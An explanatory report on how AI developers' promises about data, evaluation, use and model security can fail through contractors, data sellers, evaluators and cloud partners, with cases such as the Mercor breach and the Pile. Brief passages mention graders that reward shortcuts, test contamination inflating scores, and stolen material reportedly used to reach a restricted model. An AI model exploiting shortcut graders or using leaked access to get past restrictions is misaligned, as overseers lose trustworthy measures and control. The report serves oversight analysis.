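# How AI developers' safety commitments can fail through vendors, contractors, purchased data and cloud partners

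## What do AI developers promise, and which outside firms must help keep the promises?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, make public commitments about how they will treat data, their models and their users. Some are voluntary. In May 2024, for example, sixteen AI companies, including Microsoft, agreed to a government-backed set of promises called the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Microsoft's current rules for its most capable models, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, grew out of those commitments. Other commitments are terms in customer contracts or legal duties. The developer makes the commitment in its own name but seldom does all of the work it describes. Outside firms write and grade training examples, sell data, build tests and run computers. In this report, a supplier is any outside firm whose work or systems a commitment depends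 on, including testers and cloud companies.

### Four kinds of promise

Most commitments concern data, evaluation, use, or the security of the model itself. The subject of the sentence that states a commitment is usually the party that has taken on the duty.

"We do not train our models on your data by default," OpenAI tells business customers on a privacy page that it updated in January 2026. This promise covers only OpenAI's training of its own models, so it would still be true if a supplier handled the same data and trained its own model on it. The page does mention suppliers in its description of encryption, which covers data moving "between us and our service providers". OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* gives a longer version of the promise and lists what the models do train on, including "data provided through third-party partnerships". The promise to customers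 does not cover how those partners obtained their data.

Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or bad behaviour. "We engage qualified third parties to conduct evaluations," Microsoft writes in its framework. It adds that staff independent of the model's development team decide when to involve these third parties, who must meet relevant security standards. Microsoft promises to hire these suppliers, but the quality of their work is largely up to them.

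Promises about use concern who may use a model and for what. Developers set the rules in a usage policy and describe how they enforce it. On a Transparency Hub page about its voluntary commitments, last updated in July 2026, Anthropic says that it scans for known child abuse images "on our first-party services". It adds, "Our third-party partners maintain their own screening and detection systems." Here Anthropic describes what its partners do but makes no promise on their behalf.

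Security promises mostly concern model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Microsoft writes of models it rates as high-risk that "Model weights are encrypted," but the sentence doesn't specify who encrypts them. The omission matters little for Microsoft, which runs the infrastructure on which it trains and deploys its models. If a developer that rents its computers made the same promise, it would be making a promise about another company's machines. Anthropic is one such developer and spreads its computing across Amazon, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure.

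Occasionally two companies share responsibility for a promise. Microsoft (2023) told the British government that, for OpenAI's models inside Microsoft's products, the two companies' answers about safety "should be read together". An outsider therefore needed both documents to know which company had promised what. The companies had a joint board that reviewed models before release, and Microsoft ran a further review of its own.

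### One model, from web page to cloud platform

Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic put on the European market on 23 July 2026, is a convenient example because the company has published a training summary and a long technical report on it.

Anthropic gathers some of the data itself with a crawler, a program that collects public web pages. It says the crawler follows the instructions website owners leave for such programs. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) also lists Common Crawl, a web archive that a separate non-profit collects with its own crawler, as well as data licensed from rightsholders and private datasets from other third parties. The summary does not name the private sellers and describes their data only as "covering diverse domains and content types". Anthropic's *Model Training Notice* is slightly more specific, mentioning "non-public datasets obtained from businesses".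 The rest of the data includes printed texts, chats from users who allowed it, and synthetic data, which a model generates. Anthropic's commitment about its own crawler does not bind the other collectors. For licensed data, Anthropic promises in *How do you use personal data in model training* to do its own checking: "We undertake due diligence on the data that we license." It could keep that promise and still be deceived by a dishonest seller.

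Developers also rely on workers to pick the better of two model answers, rate answers for safety, and try to provoke the model into misbehaving. Anthropic says in the Opus 5 report that it finds these workers through "data work platforms" and that its procurement contracts include standards for their wellbeing.

Developers also train the model in training environments, which are tasks with an automatic grader that rewards success. Data firms in China that used to sell only labels now also sell the task, the simulated software around it and the grader, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). American firms are moving the same way. Mercor, which supplies human experts to AI labs, bought a maker of training environments in July 2026, according to Riley's *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (2026). The Opus 5 training summary does not show who built that model's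 tasks. Anthropic mentions prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning (training by reward), but the form has no heading for environments or their makers.

Anthropic ran most of the tests on Opus 5 itself, but outsiders had built several of them. SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science helped develop long tasks on acquiring and designing a virus. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, worked with Anthropic on two tests about biological sequences and graded the model's output on one of them using its rubric for human candidates. Because Dyno has never published the sequences, Anthropic has "high confidence" that they were not in the training data. That confidence is reasonable, but it depends on Dyno continuing to keep the sequences private. Anthropic also gave some outside evaluators unusual access to a later pair of models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, engaging them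 to test versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

Customers can buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry, which cloud companies use to offer models to their own clients.

The table sets out what each type of firm typically receives and how it could let the developer down.

| Step | Outside firm | What it receives | What it could get wrong |
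|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Data brokers, licensors, public archives | Payment and a description of the data wanted; an archive may receive nothing | Sell material it had no right to sell, or lose the provenance (the record of where data came from and on what terms) |
| Annotation | Annotation contractors and their workers | Instructions, model answers, in some arrangements users' chats | Deliver careless labels, pass off a chatbot's answers as human ones, leak the instructions |
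| Training tasks | Makers of training environments | A description of the skill the developer wants | Build a grader that rewards a shortcut, or copy tasks from a public test |
| Testing | Test writers and evaluators | Access to a model, sometimes before release or without safeguards | Let questions slip into training data, which inflates scores (contamination); test too weakly; expose the access |
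| Sale and hosting | Cloud platforms | The customer relationship and, where they run the model, its weights and traffic | Admit a customer whom the developer would refuse, miss misuse, guard the weights badly |

### Tiers and flow-down clauses

A developer's direct suppliers are called tier one, their own suppliers are tier two, and so on. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on the hidden side of the Chinese data trade, describes a five-million-yuan order that passes from subcontractor to subcontractor until the price per item is between 1.5 and 3 yuan. The figures come from the trade press and deserve some caution, but the mechanism is fairly ordinary. Each firm keeps a margin and passes on the work, with as much of the original instructions as it chooses to include.

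A contract generally binds only the parties to it, so a developer that wants to impose a duty on a tier-two firm needs its tier-one supplier to do it. The usual tool is a flow-down clause, which obliges a supplier, and its own suppliers in turn, to meet a duty that the customer has accepted. Anthropic has one for its vendors, who "must apply equivalent standards across their own supply chains". Google requires suppliers to make their own suppliers, vendors and contractors comply with its Supplier Code. The chip designer AMD requires its suppliers to have at least "their next tier suppliers" acknowledge and implement its code. That requirement is part of the code, so a next-tier supplier that implemented all of it would bind its own suppliers too.

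These clauses pass on only the duties written into them. AMD's code sets social and environmental standards. Anthropic's covers legal compliance, labour and human rights, responsible sourcing, and data protection, and vendors that hold the company's data or infrastructure accept further security terms, including independent audits. Rules on how hard to test a model for knowledge of bioweapons, or which customers to turn away, would need their own terms. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2024) comes closer to passing on the promise a customer cares about, because in it OpenAI agreed to make people working on its behalf comply with the data protection duties that bind OpenAI itself. On this point, the contract gave a business customer more than the sentence on the website does.

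### Four points of failure

Suppose a developer called Alder tells its customers, "We do not train our models on your chats." Alder sends chats that its software flags as abusive to Birch, a contractor whose staff read them and decide what to do. Birch subcontracts its night-shift work to a smaller firm, Cedar. All three companies are invented.

Cedar uses the chats to train a moderation model, which it sells to other companies. Alder has trained nothing, so its promise is literally true. A customer could understandably misread the promise to mean that the chats would not end up in anyone's model. This is a failure of scope, because the promise does not cover the supplier.

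After complaints, Alder widens its promise to say that nobody who handles customers' chats will train on them. Its agreement with Birch predates the change. Like Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement*, it has a section on confidential information, but it has no term on training or subcontractors. Cedar never accepted the new duty. Alder's promise is now false because no contract forbids what Cedar is doing, though privacy law may.

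Alder adds a flow-down clause to the agreement and Cedar signs it, but Cedar then carries on as before. Alder has a failure of visibility because it receives only a verdict on each chat, and the verdicts are the same whether Cedar deleted its copies or kept them. Buyers of training data have much the same problem. Huxiu reports that Chinese developers now train with and without a supplier's data to measure what it adds, and blacklist suppliers whose data turn out to be messy. This is a sensible way to test whether data are useful, but it cannot show whether the seller had any right to them.

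Then a former employee of Cedar tells Alder everything. Alder could insist that Birch drop Cedar, but Cedar has the only reviewers for several languages that Alder needs, so Alder only sends a warning letter. The customers have no contract with Cedar, and their chats have already shaped its model. The promise fails here because no remedy follows the breach. Real supplier codes give buyers considerable discretion over how to respond to a breach. In a 2022 version of its supply chain standards, Amazon reserved the right to end a relationship at any time, but said only that it would consider doing so if a supplier refused an assessment or falsified records.

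Alder's narrow promise was easy to keep, unlike its wide one. Developers therefore have a reason to leave suppliers out of their promises even if they don't want to mislead anyone.

The scope of a promise also affects which complaints a customer can fairly make. While the narrow promise was in force, Alder did not break it, because it never covered Cedar. Developers sometimes state such limits explicitly. In its terms for schools, Anthropic states that features from third parties "are not Services" and that it is not responsible for them. A school harmed by such a feature might have good reason to be angry, but it could not say that Anthropic had broken its commitment in those terms.

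If thieves broke into Birch's servers and copied the chats, Alder's promise about training would still hold, because nobody would have trained on them. The theft would point to a broken promise only if Alder had also promised particular protections, such as independent audits of every firm that holds its data, and Birch lacked them.

### Why developers use suppliers at all

One reason developers can't easily avoid these failures by doing everything themselves is that training models takes so much skilled labour. Recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour to train models in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and platforms such as Mercor place doctors and engineers in similar work. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models),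 according to figures from The Information cited in 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026). The company pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to the experts, which would come to about $400 million in six months. Few developers would want to recruit, vet and pay that workforce for tasks that change from month to month. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all Mercor's customers, so one bad practice there could undermine all three developers' promises.

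Cloud platforms bring customers to AI developers. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and says this lets organisations adopt it through the provider they already use.

Testing needs outside evaluators because a developer has an interest in the results of tests on its own model. For this reason, Anthropic works with government institutes in Britain and the United States and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Although closer supervision would make a contractor like Cedar more trustworthy, an evaluator would be less trustworthy if the developer watched and directed its every step, because its opinion would no longer be independent.

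## What happens to promises when annotation work is contracted out?

An annotation project usually begins with written instructions in which the developer explains what a good answer looks like, which mistakes matter most and what to do when a helpful answer carries some risk. An annotation contractor then finds people with the right background, gives them tasks through a website and pays them. Anyone who does the work therefore learns something about the model's weaknesses and what the developer wants from it next, which most developers would rather keep secret.

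Sometimes the developer runs the annotation platform itself. According to Mercor (2026), many of its customers use their own platforms, which keeps some of their material off Mercor's systems. Mercor still holds the data it collects about workers, and its staff still discuss the project with the client.

Contractors often hire through other contractors. Google gets ratings of its Gemini chatbot from GlobalLogic, an engineering firm that employs some raters itself and hires others through staffing companies. *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (Bansal, 2025) reported that GlobalLogic's own senior raters earned $28 to $32 an hour, while those from the staffing companies earned $18 to $22 for the same work. A promise by Google about pay would have to pass through both GlobalLogic and a staffing company to reach the lower-paid raters.

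Contractors check annotators' work whether a project pays by the task, which rewards haste, or by the hour, which can reward dawdling. They include questions whose answers they already know, ask experienced workers to review other workers' answers, or give the same item to several people and take the majority view. If each worker judges an item correctly 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote among three will be right about 90% of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). But if all three ask the same chatbot, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the vote will improve accuracy very little.

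Rival developers commonly share a contractor. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), tells prospective clients that AI labs and other companies use the same experts and evaluation methods. "What we learn on one side makes us better on the other," he writes. That is probably true and a good reason to hire Mercor, but it also means each lab has to trust Mercor to distinguish general lessons from those that belong to the client who paid for them. Mercor's range of clients may soon widen, since it plans to open an office in Asia in 2027 and is seeking Chinese model developers as customers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

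A change of ownership can upset such an arrangement. In June 2025 Meta bought a large stake in Scale AI, then the best-known annotation firm. *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) reported that OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale by the following week. A developer can stop sending instructions to a firm that a rival partly owns, but the firm's staff will still know the earlier ones.

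### The Mercor breach

In March 2026 an intruder got into Mercor's systems through LiteLLM, a free, open-source library that connects applications to AI services. In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM executives Dholakia and Jaff (2026) traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that their team ran on its own code and that someone had tampered with. LiteLLM advertised security certificates, but its team had stored its publishing credentials where every step of the release process, including the scanner, could read them. On 24 March the attackers used the credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM. PyPI, the public index from which programmers download Python packages, quarantined both after about 40 minutes.

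That was long enough to reach Mercor. The malicious code collected passwords and access keys for cloud accounts, databases and other systems, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). An intruder then had access to some of Mercor's systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded personal data, according to Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), which went to affected workers in June. (The notice calls LiteLLM a "code scanning tool", apparently confusing it with Trivy.)

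Counting from a developer such as OpenAI, Mercor is tier one, LiteLLM tier two and Trivy tier three. A flow-down clause would have been little use here, because a company can install a free library without negotiating a contract that could include one. A developer could instead require Mercor to vet the software it installs. Mercor says it has since audited all its third-party dependencies, tightened its cloud security policies and begun regularly replacing its access keys.

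At first Mercor confirmed only that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected and that outside experts were investigating. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, said it had as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples that appeared to include Slack messages, internal tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The allegedly stolen data included 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte database of users and roughly three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) pointed out that Mercor had not validated the four-terabyte total, two days after The Next Web presented it as Mercor's own finding.

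Mercor published its own findings on 25 June. It said that "only a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, but did not give a number. It also described the impact on customer information as "very limited". Its statement about experts may conflict less with the lawsuits than it seems to, because the more than 40,000 victims claimed by plaintiffs would be less than 1% of five million.

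Mercor's statement about customers is harder to weigh. A rival could learn more from a few pages of instructions than from a terabyte of job interviews, so the amount of data is a poor measure of the harm. Unauthorised users later drew on material from the breach to reach Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, according to the security firm Halborn (2026). Mercor says it has shared specific findings with each customer, so the labs may know what they lost, but the public does not. Mercor has not reported any loss of chats from the labs' own users. If there was none, the breach did not break the developers' privacy promises to those users, though the developers' training methods may no longer be secret.

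Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects as it investigated whether the thieves had obtained its proprietary training data. In April a Meta spokesman confirmed the pause to the *Wall Street Journal*, Anthropic declined to comment and OpenAI did not respond, according to Bindley (2026), in *USA*. Meta had still not resumed work in July, as 茄子 reported. Meta has since said that it ended the relationship after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*, an undated trade report. Yet Mercor wrote in June, during Meta's pause, that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us", which can be true only if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

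Mercor's business did not visibly suffer, whatever the labs did in private. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025. A contractor has less reason to fear losing one customer when the others are buying more.

Several workers sued on 1 April, and Bindley counted at least seven class actions three weeks later. One of the broadest is *Ananthula v. Mercor*, filed on 21 April. According to *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the law firms that brought the case, the plaintiffs allege that the stolen data included facial biometrics, background checks, bank details and screenshots that monitoring software had taken on workers' own devices. Plaintiffs also object to Mercor's alleged conduct before the theft, such as sharing background checks with partners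 in violation of federal rules and using recorded job interviews to train AI models. Mercor calls the claims speculative and says it will contest them. Published accounts of these cases so far report no ruling.

The workers' claims may not be heard in court. Mercor's agreement with them contains an arbitration provision, according to ClaimsHero, a law firm advertising for clients to bring individual claims under it. If judges enforce the provision, many of the workers would have to bring their claims one at a time before a private arbitrator. The class actions would shrink or disappear, and the public would probably learn less about what happened.

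### Open files and private chats

Scale AI's clients had a similar problem in 2025, although no hacking was involved. In June, Business Insider reported that Scale was running projects for Google, Meta and xAI out of Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Its reporters found 85 such documents, totaling thousands of pages. Some were instruction manuals marked confidential, and others listed contractors' private email addresses or named workers whom Scale suspected of cheating. Outsiders could also edit some of the files. Scale said that it was investigating and had disabled public sharing from the systems it manages.

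An open link is convenient for a firm with thousands of short-term workers, because nobody has to set up or close their accounts. A client could easily have found the problem by opening one of its own project links while logged out.

Sometimes the exposed material belongs to the developer's users. In August 2025 Business Insider spoke to contractors who had reviewed real conversations with Meta's chatbot through Scale's Outlier platform and a rival, Alignerr. They described chats containing names, phone numbers, email addresses and intimate photographs. Some who had also worked for other developers said such details were more common in Meta's projects. Meta replied that it has strict policies on access to personal data, limits what contractors see and tells them how to handle any personal information they come across.

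Early in 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten published an investigation of Meta's smart glasses, which have a camera and a built-in assistant. Workers at the annotation contractor Sama in Nairobi told the papers that they had labelled footage of people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. Meta's software was supposed to blur faces, but the workers said it sometimes failed. Meta answered that contractors sometimes review what people share with its assistant, as its privacy policy explains, and that it filters the material first.

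These accounts come mostly from workers who spoke anonymously, and they don't establish how often private material gets through. But Meta did not dispute that contractors see some of what users share. A filter that worked on 99% of a million clips would still let through 10,000. The people in the footage include partners and passers-by who never accepted Meta's terms.

Because Meta made the disclosure in a privacy policy, it may have kept its word and still surprised many users. A company could likewise keep a promise not to train on customers' data while a contractor's staff read that data.

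### When the human answer comes from a chatbot

Developers pay for human work because they want a judgement that did not come from a model. Workers have an incentive to use a model anyway, particularly when they earn a fixed amount per task.

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, was the first well-known attempt to measure how often online workers use language models to do their tasks. The researchers hired 44 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to write summaries of medical research abstracts. They trained a classifier to tell human summaries from synthetic ones and recorded keystrokes to see whether workers had typed or pasted their text. They estimated that between 33% and 46% of the workers had used a language model. The study was small and chatbots are unusually good at summarizing, so the estimate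 does not apply to annotation in general.

Veselovsky and a larger group followed it with *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, which appeared in a journal in 2025. When workers got no instructions about chatbots, around 30% used one to write a summary. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder to do so, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut the rate by about half.

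The same study found that summaries written with a model were good but rather similar to one another, while workers the researchers had asked not to use a model left out more of the essential information. A contractor that scores its workers on quality alone could therefore end up promoting those who cheat by using a model.

In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Zhang, Xu and Alvero asked participants from an online research platform whether they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions, and 34% said they had. The real share may well have been higher, since some people presumably did not want to admit it.

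All three studies looked at ordinary online workers doing short writing tasks for researchers. There is some evidence from commercial annotation too. Inc. magazine reported in June 2025, citing internal Scale AI documents, that a programme serving Google had struggled for about a year with contributors who submitted junk, including chatbot text. Scale disputed the story. A civil rights attorney on $400 an hour has more to lose by submitting chatbot text than someone earning a dollar per summary, and may take more pride in the work. But models have improved a lot since 2023, so an expert who uses one today will be much harder to catch.

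The studies also measured writing, where chatbot use leaves traces. A worker who only has to pick the better of two answers can ask a chatbot on a phone, and the resulting click will look like anyone else's. A majority vote won't expose this if the other workers are consulting the same model.

Contractors can watch their workers more closely. Software that takes regular screenshots would catch some of the people who keep a chatbot open in another window. But it would also store whatever else was on those screens, and the *Ananthula* plaintiffs say the intruder took screenshots of that kind from Mercor. A developer that demands proof of human work may be asking its contractor to collect data that neither of them can keep safe.

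Annotators who use a chatbot are not always in breach of contract. Some projects ask them to edit a model's draft, and in others the contract may not mention chatbots. Their chatbot use becomes a problem for a developer's commitments when the developer tells the public that people judged its model's answers but has no way of knowing whether they did.

### Work that belongs to a former employer

AI developers value experts partly for the work they did in earlier jobs, and some of that work is saved in files. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI and the contractor Handshake AI were asking people to upload real work from past or current jobs, to help measure how well AI agents do professional tasks. Contractors were told to upload the actual document, spreadsheet or presentation, not a summary. They were also told to remove confidential and personal information first, and were pointed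 to a ChatGPT tool to help do this. OpenAI declined to comment.

The request is documented, but that does not show that anybody handed over a trade secret or that one ended up in a model. Still, OpenAI was leaving a difficult legal judgement to the person with the least reason to be strict, since a consultant who uploads a client presentation is paid for it. Deleting the client's name does not settle who owns the rest, and many employment contracts give the employer rights over whatever staff produce. The developer sees only the cleaned-up file and, at most, the worker's assurance that it is fine to use.

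According to Bindley, plaintiffs say that Mercor trained clients' models on materials that other companies may own. That ownership is uncertain because the former employers are not the ones suing. Mercor denies the claims in the lawsuits. Foody said in 2025 that Mercor tells its experts not to upload documents from previous workplaces, but he acknowledged that it could happen with so many people involved.

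Annotation firms have accused each other of something similar. In September 2025 Scale AI sued Mercor and a former employee who had moved there, alleging that he had taken more than 100 confidential documents about Scale's customers. Mercor said that it had no interest in Scale's secrets, had not looked at the files, and had offered to have him destroy them.

A rule against uploading old work would be a contract term between the contractor and the worker. The former employer is not a party to the contract and usually won't know that the file was uploaded. If nobody who knows has a reason to complain, workers can break the rule many times before anyone else finds out.

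### Pay and disturbing material

Developers also make promises about the annotators themselves, such as the wellbeing standards in Anthropic's procurement contracts. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, worked with the non-profit Partnership on AI on guidelines, published in 2022, that call for paying at least the local living wage.

Investigators have mostly found problems where the work is poorly paid, the material is horrible, or both. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) describes the best-known case, in which OpenAI hired Sama in 2021 to label passages about sexual abuse, violence and hate speech so that it could build a filter for ChatGPT. OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour, but the workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2, or at most 16% of that. Sama said the rate also had to cover its other costs. That is a fair point, but Mercor,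 another vendor, passes on about two-thirds of its revenue to its workers.

Four of the workers told Perrigo the job had scarred them mentally. Sama said they could see trained therapists, but the workers said the sessions were rare and did not help. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. The price OpenAI paid was enough to cover much better wages, but it did not ensure that the workers would get them.

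Google gave a similar answer about its Gemini raters in 2025, after GlobalLogic laid off more than 200 people during a dispute over pay and conditions. Google told Bansal that the raters worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors, that those employers were responsible for working conditions, and that Google audits its suppliers against its Supplier Code. Both companies described employment law more or less accurately, but a reader of Google's supplier standards could reasonably think that Google had taken on some of the responsibility.

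In January 2025 a group of American contractors sued Scale AI in California, alleging that it had made them work with prompts and images about suicide, abuse and violence without proper protection. Scale replied that it warns workers about sensitive content, lets them opt out at any time and offers them wellness programmes. The US Department of Labor had been investigating Scale's compliance with labour law since 2024, but dropped the inquiry in May 2025.

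Courts have gone further in cases about content moderators, who remove disturbing posts from social networks and often work for the same contractors. In 2020 Facebook agreed, without admitting wrongdoing, to pay $52 million to American moderators who said the job had damaged their mental health, although outside vendors had employed them. In September 2024 Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled that former moderators could sue Meta there, even though Meta argued that it had no presence in the country and that Sama had been their employer. The court did not decide whether Meta owed them anything.

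## Can a developer know where purchased or inherited data came from?

Annotators follow a developer's instructions, so someone in the chain usually knows who produced each label. Most other training data existed before any developer asked for it, and people unconnected to the developer gathered it for other purposes. To keep a promise about such data, a developer needs to know where an item came from, whether the people who made it or appear in it agreed to this use, and what terms its owner attached. A seller may know one of these but not the others, and a photo's origin can be clear even if the person in it never agreed to any use.

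Second-hand data reaches developers by several routes, and each tends to lose something different.

| Route | How it works | What gets lost, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed archive | A publisher, forum or picture library sells access to its collection | Consent, if contributors joined before anyone thought of training AI on their work |
| Data broker | A firm buys or scrapes material from many places and resells it | Origin, when the broker merges its sources or keeps them secret |
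| Someone else's crawl | A non-profit or a hired company copies web pages | Site owners' instructions, when the crawler ignores them; later deletions, because the copy stays the same |
| Open dataset built from older ones | Researchers merge, clean and republish earlier collections | Licence terms, when the person uploading the result gives it one new licence |
| Contributor marketplace | People upload their own work and the platform licenses it to buyers | How the contributor made the work, if the upload form doesn't ask |

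Ordinary data cleaning makes sources even harder to trace. Developers remove duplicates from training data because repeated text wastes computing time. If a novel appears on its publisher's site and on a pirate site, the software keeps one copy. Unless someone recorded the source beforehand, nobody can tell from the file which site that copy came from.

### How often the licence goes missing

The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning and legal researchers, has made the best-known attempt to measure this. Its 2024 paper, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre et al.), traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their creators and compared the licences it found with those listed on popular hosting sites. The sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of the datasets and had error rates above 50%. Mistakes on Hugging Face, one of the largest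 sites, often made a dataset look freer to use than its creators intended.

By reading the original papers and project pages, the researchers cut the share with no known licence to about 30%. Much of the missing information therefore existed, but nobody had copied it across. A developer could do the same research, though it takes people with some legal training. The sample consisted largely of datasets for fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of particular tasks. These datasets are fairly small and often come with a paper. The same method would be harder to apply to a crawl of a billion web pages, which lacks a paper documenting each source.

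A later audit by the same initiative covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, yet over 80% of the content in the widely used datasets came from sources that restrict commercial use. A developer that reads only the dataset's licence will miss many of the restrictions on its sources.

Consent also changes after the data is collected. The initiative's *Consent in Crisis* (2024) examined 14,000 web domains that supply common training sets, including C4, a cleaned-up copy of Common Crawl pages from 2019. Over a single year, site owners fully closed off the sources of about 5% of C4's text, and 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources, but anyone who downloads C4 today still gets those pages.

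Licence terms are also lost after a model is trained. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt et al., 2025) traced licences from models to the applications built on them and found that 35.5% of these transitions replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones.

Courts may decide that some training on unlicensed work is lawful, and these licensing errors would then do developers less harm. But a promise to use only licensed data goes further than a promise to obey copyright law, and a developer can't keep it without accurate licence information.

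### The Pile: a clear origin and no permission

Good records of where data came from do not help if nobody acts on them. In 2020 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pile, a free collection of text for training language models. One part of it, YouTube Subtitles, contained the subtitles of 173,536 videos from more than 48,000 channels, according to Proof News' *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI*. EleutherAI's founder, Sid Black, chose the videos with 495 search terms, from "quantum chromodynamics" to "cake recipe", and collected the subtitles with a script that requested them as a viewer's browser would. YouTube's terms forbid automated access, and none of the creators who spoke to Proof News had known that their subtitles were taken.

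EleutherAI described the dataset in a research paper, and Black documented his method publicly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A developer considering the Pile could have found out in an afternoon how the subtitles got into it.

Anthropic confirmed that it used the Pile for Claude. Its spokesperson said YouTube's terms cover direct use of the platform, which is "distinct from use of The Pile dataset", and referred questions about possible violations to the Pile's authors. EleutherAI did not respond to Proof News. Salesforce said the dataset was publicly available and that it had built its model for academic and research purposes, although it later released the model to the public. Nvidia declined to comment. Pixel Envy's *YouTube Subtitles Included in Large Data Set* noted that Apple, which had trained its OpenELM model on the Pile, said the model does not power any of its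 AI features.

Anthropic may well be right about the contract, since a company that downloads a file from EleutherAI has not agreed to YouTube's terms by doing so. But by that reasoning, any developer could avoid a website's rules by waiting for someone else to copy the site. The creators had few ways to object. Pixel Envy pointed out that channel owners cannot write crawler instructions for their own channels, because only YouTube controls the file that contains them. Deleting a video didn't help either, since the dataset still holds subtitles from more than 12,000 videos that are no longer on YouTube.

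Authors have sued over another part of the Pile, Books3, which contains the text of more than 180,000 books, many of them under copyright. They voluntarily dropped a case against EleutherAI. Other suits have targeted companies, including Apple and Salesforce, that allegedly trained on Books3 or on datasets containing it, according to B2B News (2025). Anthropic settled a similar claim for $1.5 billion in September 2025, but that settlement concerned pirated books and gave the YouTube creators nothing.

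### Adobe's licensed pictures

Adobe built much of its AI marketing on avoiding datasets like the Pile. When it launched its Firefly image generator in 2023, it presented Firefly as a "commercially safe" alternative to rivals such as Midjourney, which were trained on images scraped from the web. Adobe still says of Firefly, "We only train on content where we have rights or permission to do so."

Much of that content comes from Adobe Stock, a marketplace where photographers and illustrators license their work. Some contributors were selling images they had made with AI generators, including Midjourney, and Adobe trained Firefly on them. Bloomberg's *Adobe’s ‘Ethical’ AI Firefly Used Rivals’ AI Images for Training* (2024) reported that Adobe had never made this clear in its many presentations about Firefly's training data. AI-generated images made up about 5% of that data, according to The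 Decoder's *Adobe trained its AI image generator on Midjourney images, but it's complicated*.

Adobe's upload form required contributors to mark an image as AI-generated but not to say which generator they had used, MarketBeat (2024) reported. Adobe therefore could not check whether the generator's terms allowed its images to be used for training. Midjourney's terms, for example, prohibited using its images to train AI models. Adobe also could not find out what pictures the generator had been trained on. Some Adobe employees had objected to using the images while Firefly was in early development.

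Adobe replied that every image submitted to Adobe Stock, including the "very small subset" made with AI, goes through rigorous moderation. Moderators look for trademarks, recognisable characters, logos and artists' names. These checks should catch an obvious copy of a cartoon character, but a moderator looking at a generic mountain landscape cannot tell whose photographs were used to train the model that made it.

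According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Adobe's 'Ethical' Firefly AI Was Trained on Midjourney Images* (2024), Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet thought that training on those images probably did not make Firefly less commercially safe, but did undermine the idea that it was unique. That seems right. Adobe had a licence from each contributor, so its promise was literally true, but customers who chose Firefly because it did not depend on scraped art were getting a model that depended on it indirectly.

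Adobe is currently being sued over a different product, SlimLM, a family of small language models that can run on phones. Adobe trained SlimLM on SlimPajama, a dataset that the chip company Cerebras published in 2023. The complaint in *Kleiner v Adobe* (2026) describes SlimPajama as a cleaned and deduplicated copy of an earlier dataset, RedPajama, which contained Books3. If that is correct, a pirated book passed through three datasets before it reached Adobe, and nobody could have told from the names of the last two that they contained it.

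The author Elizabeth Lyon filed the first of these copyright suits in December 2025. One judge now has both her case and Kleiner's, and Adobe has answered Lyon's complaint, according to the law blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World. Shareholders have also sued Adobe's directors and officers, most recently in June 2026, alleging that Adobe told investors it trained its AI on licensed content while relying on unlicensed material in SlimPajama. Published accounts of the suits report no ruling on the merits so far. The promise on Adobe's website names only Firefly, so the shareholders may have to show that Adobe made a broader claim elsewhere, or that investors could reasonably have read the promise more broadly.

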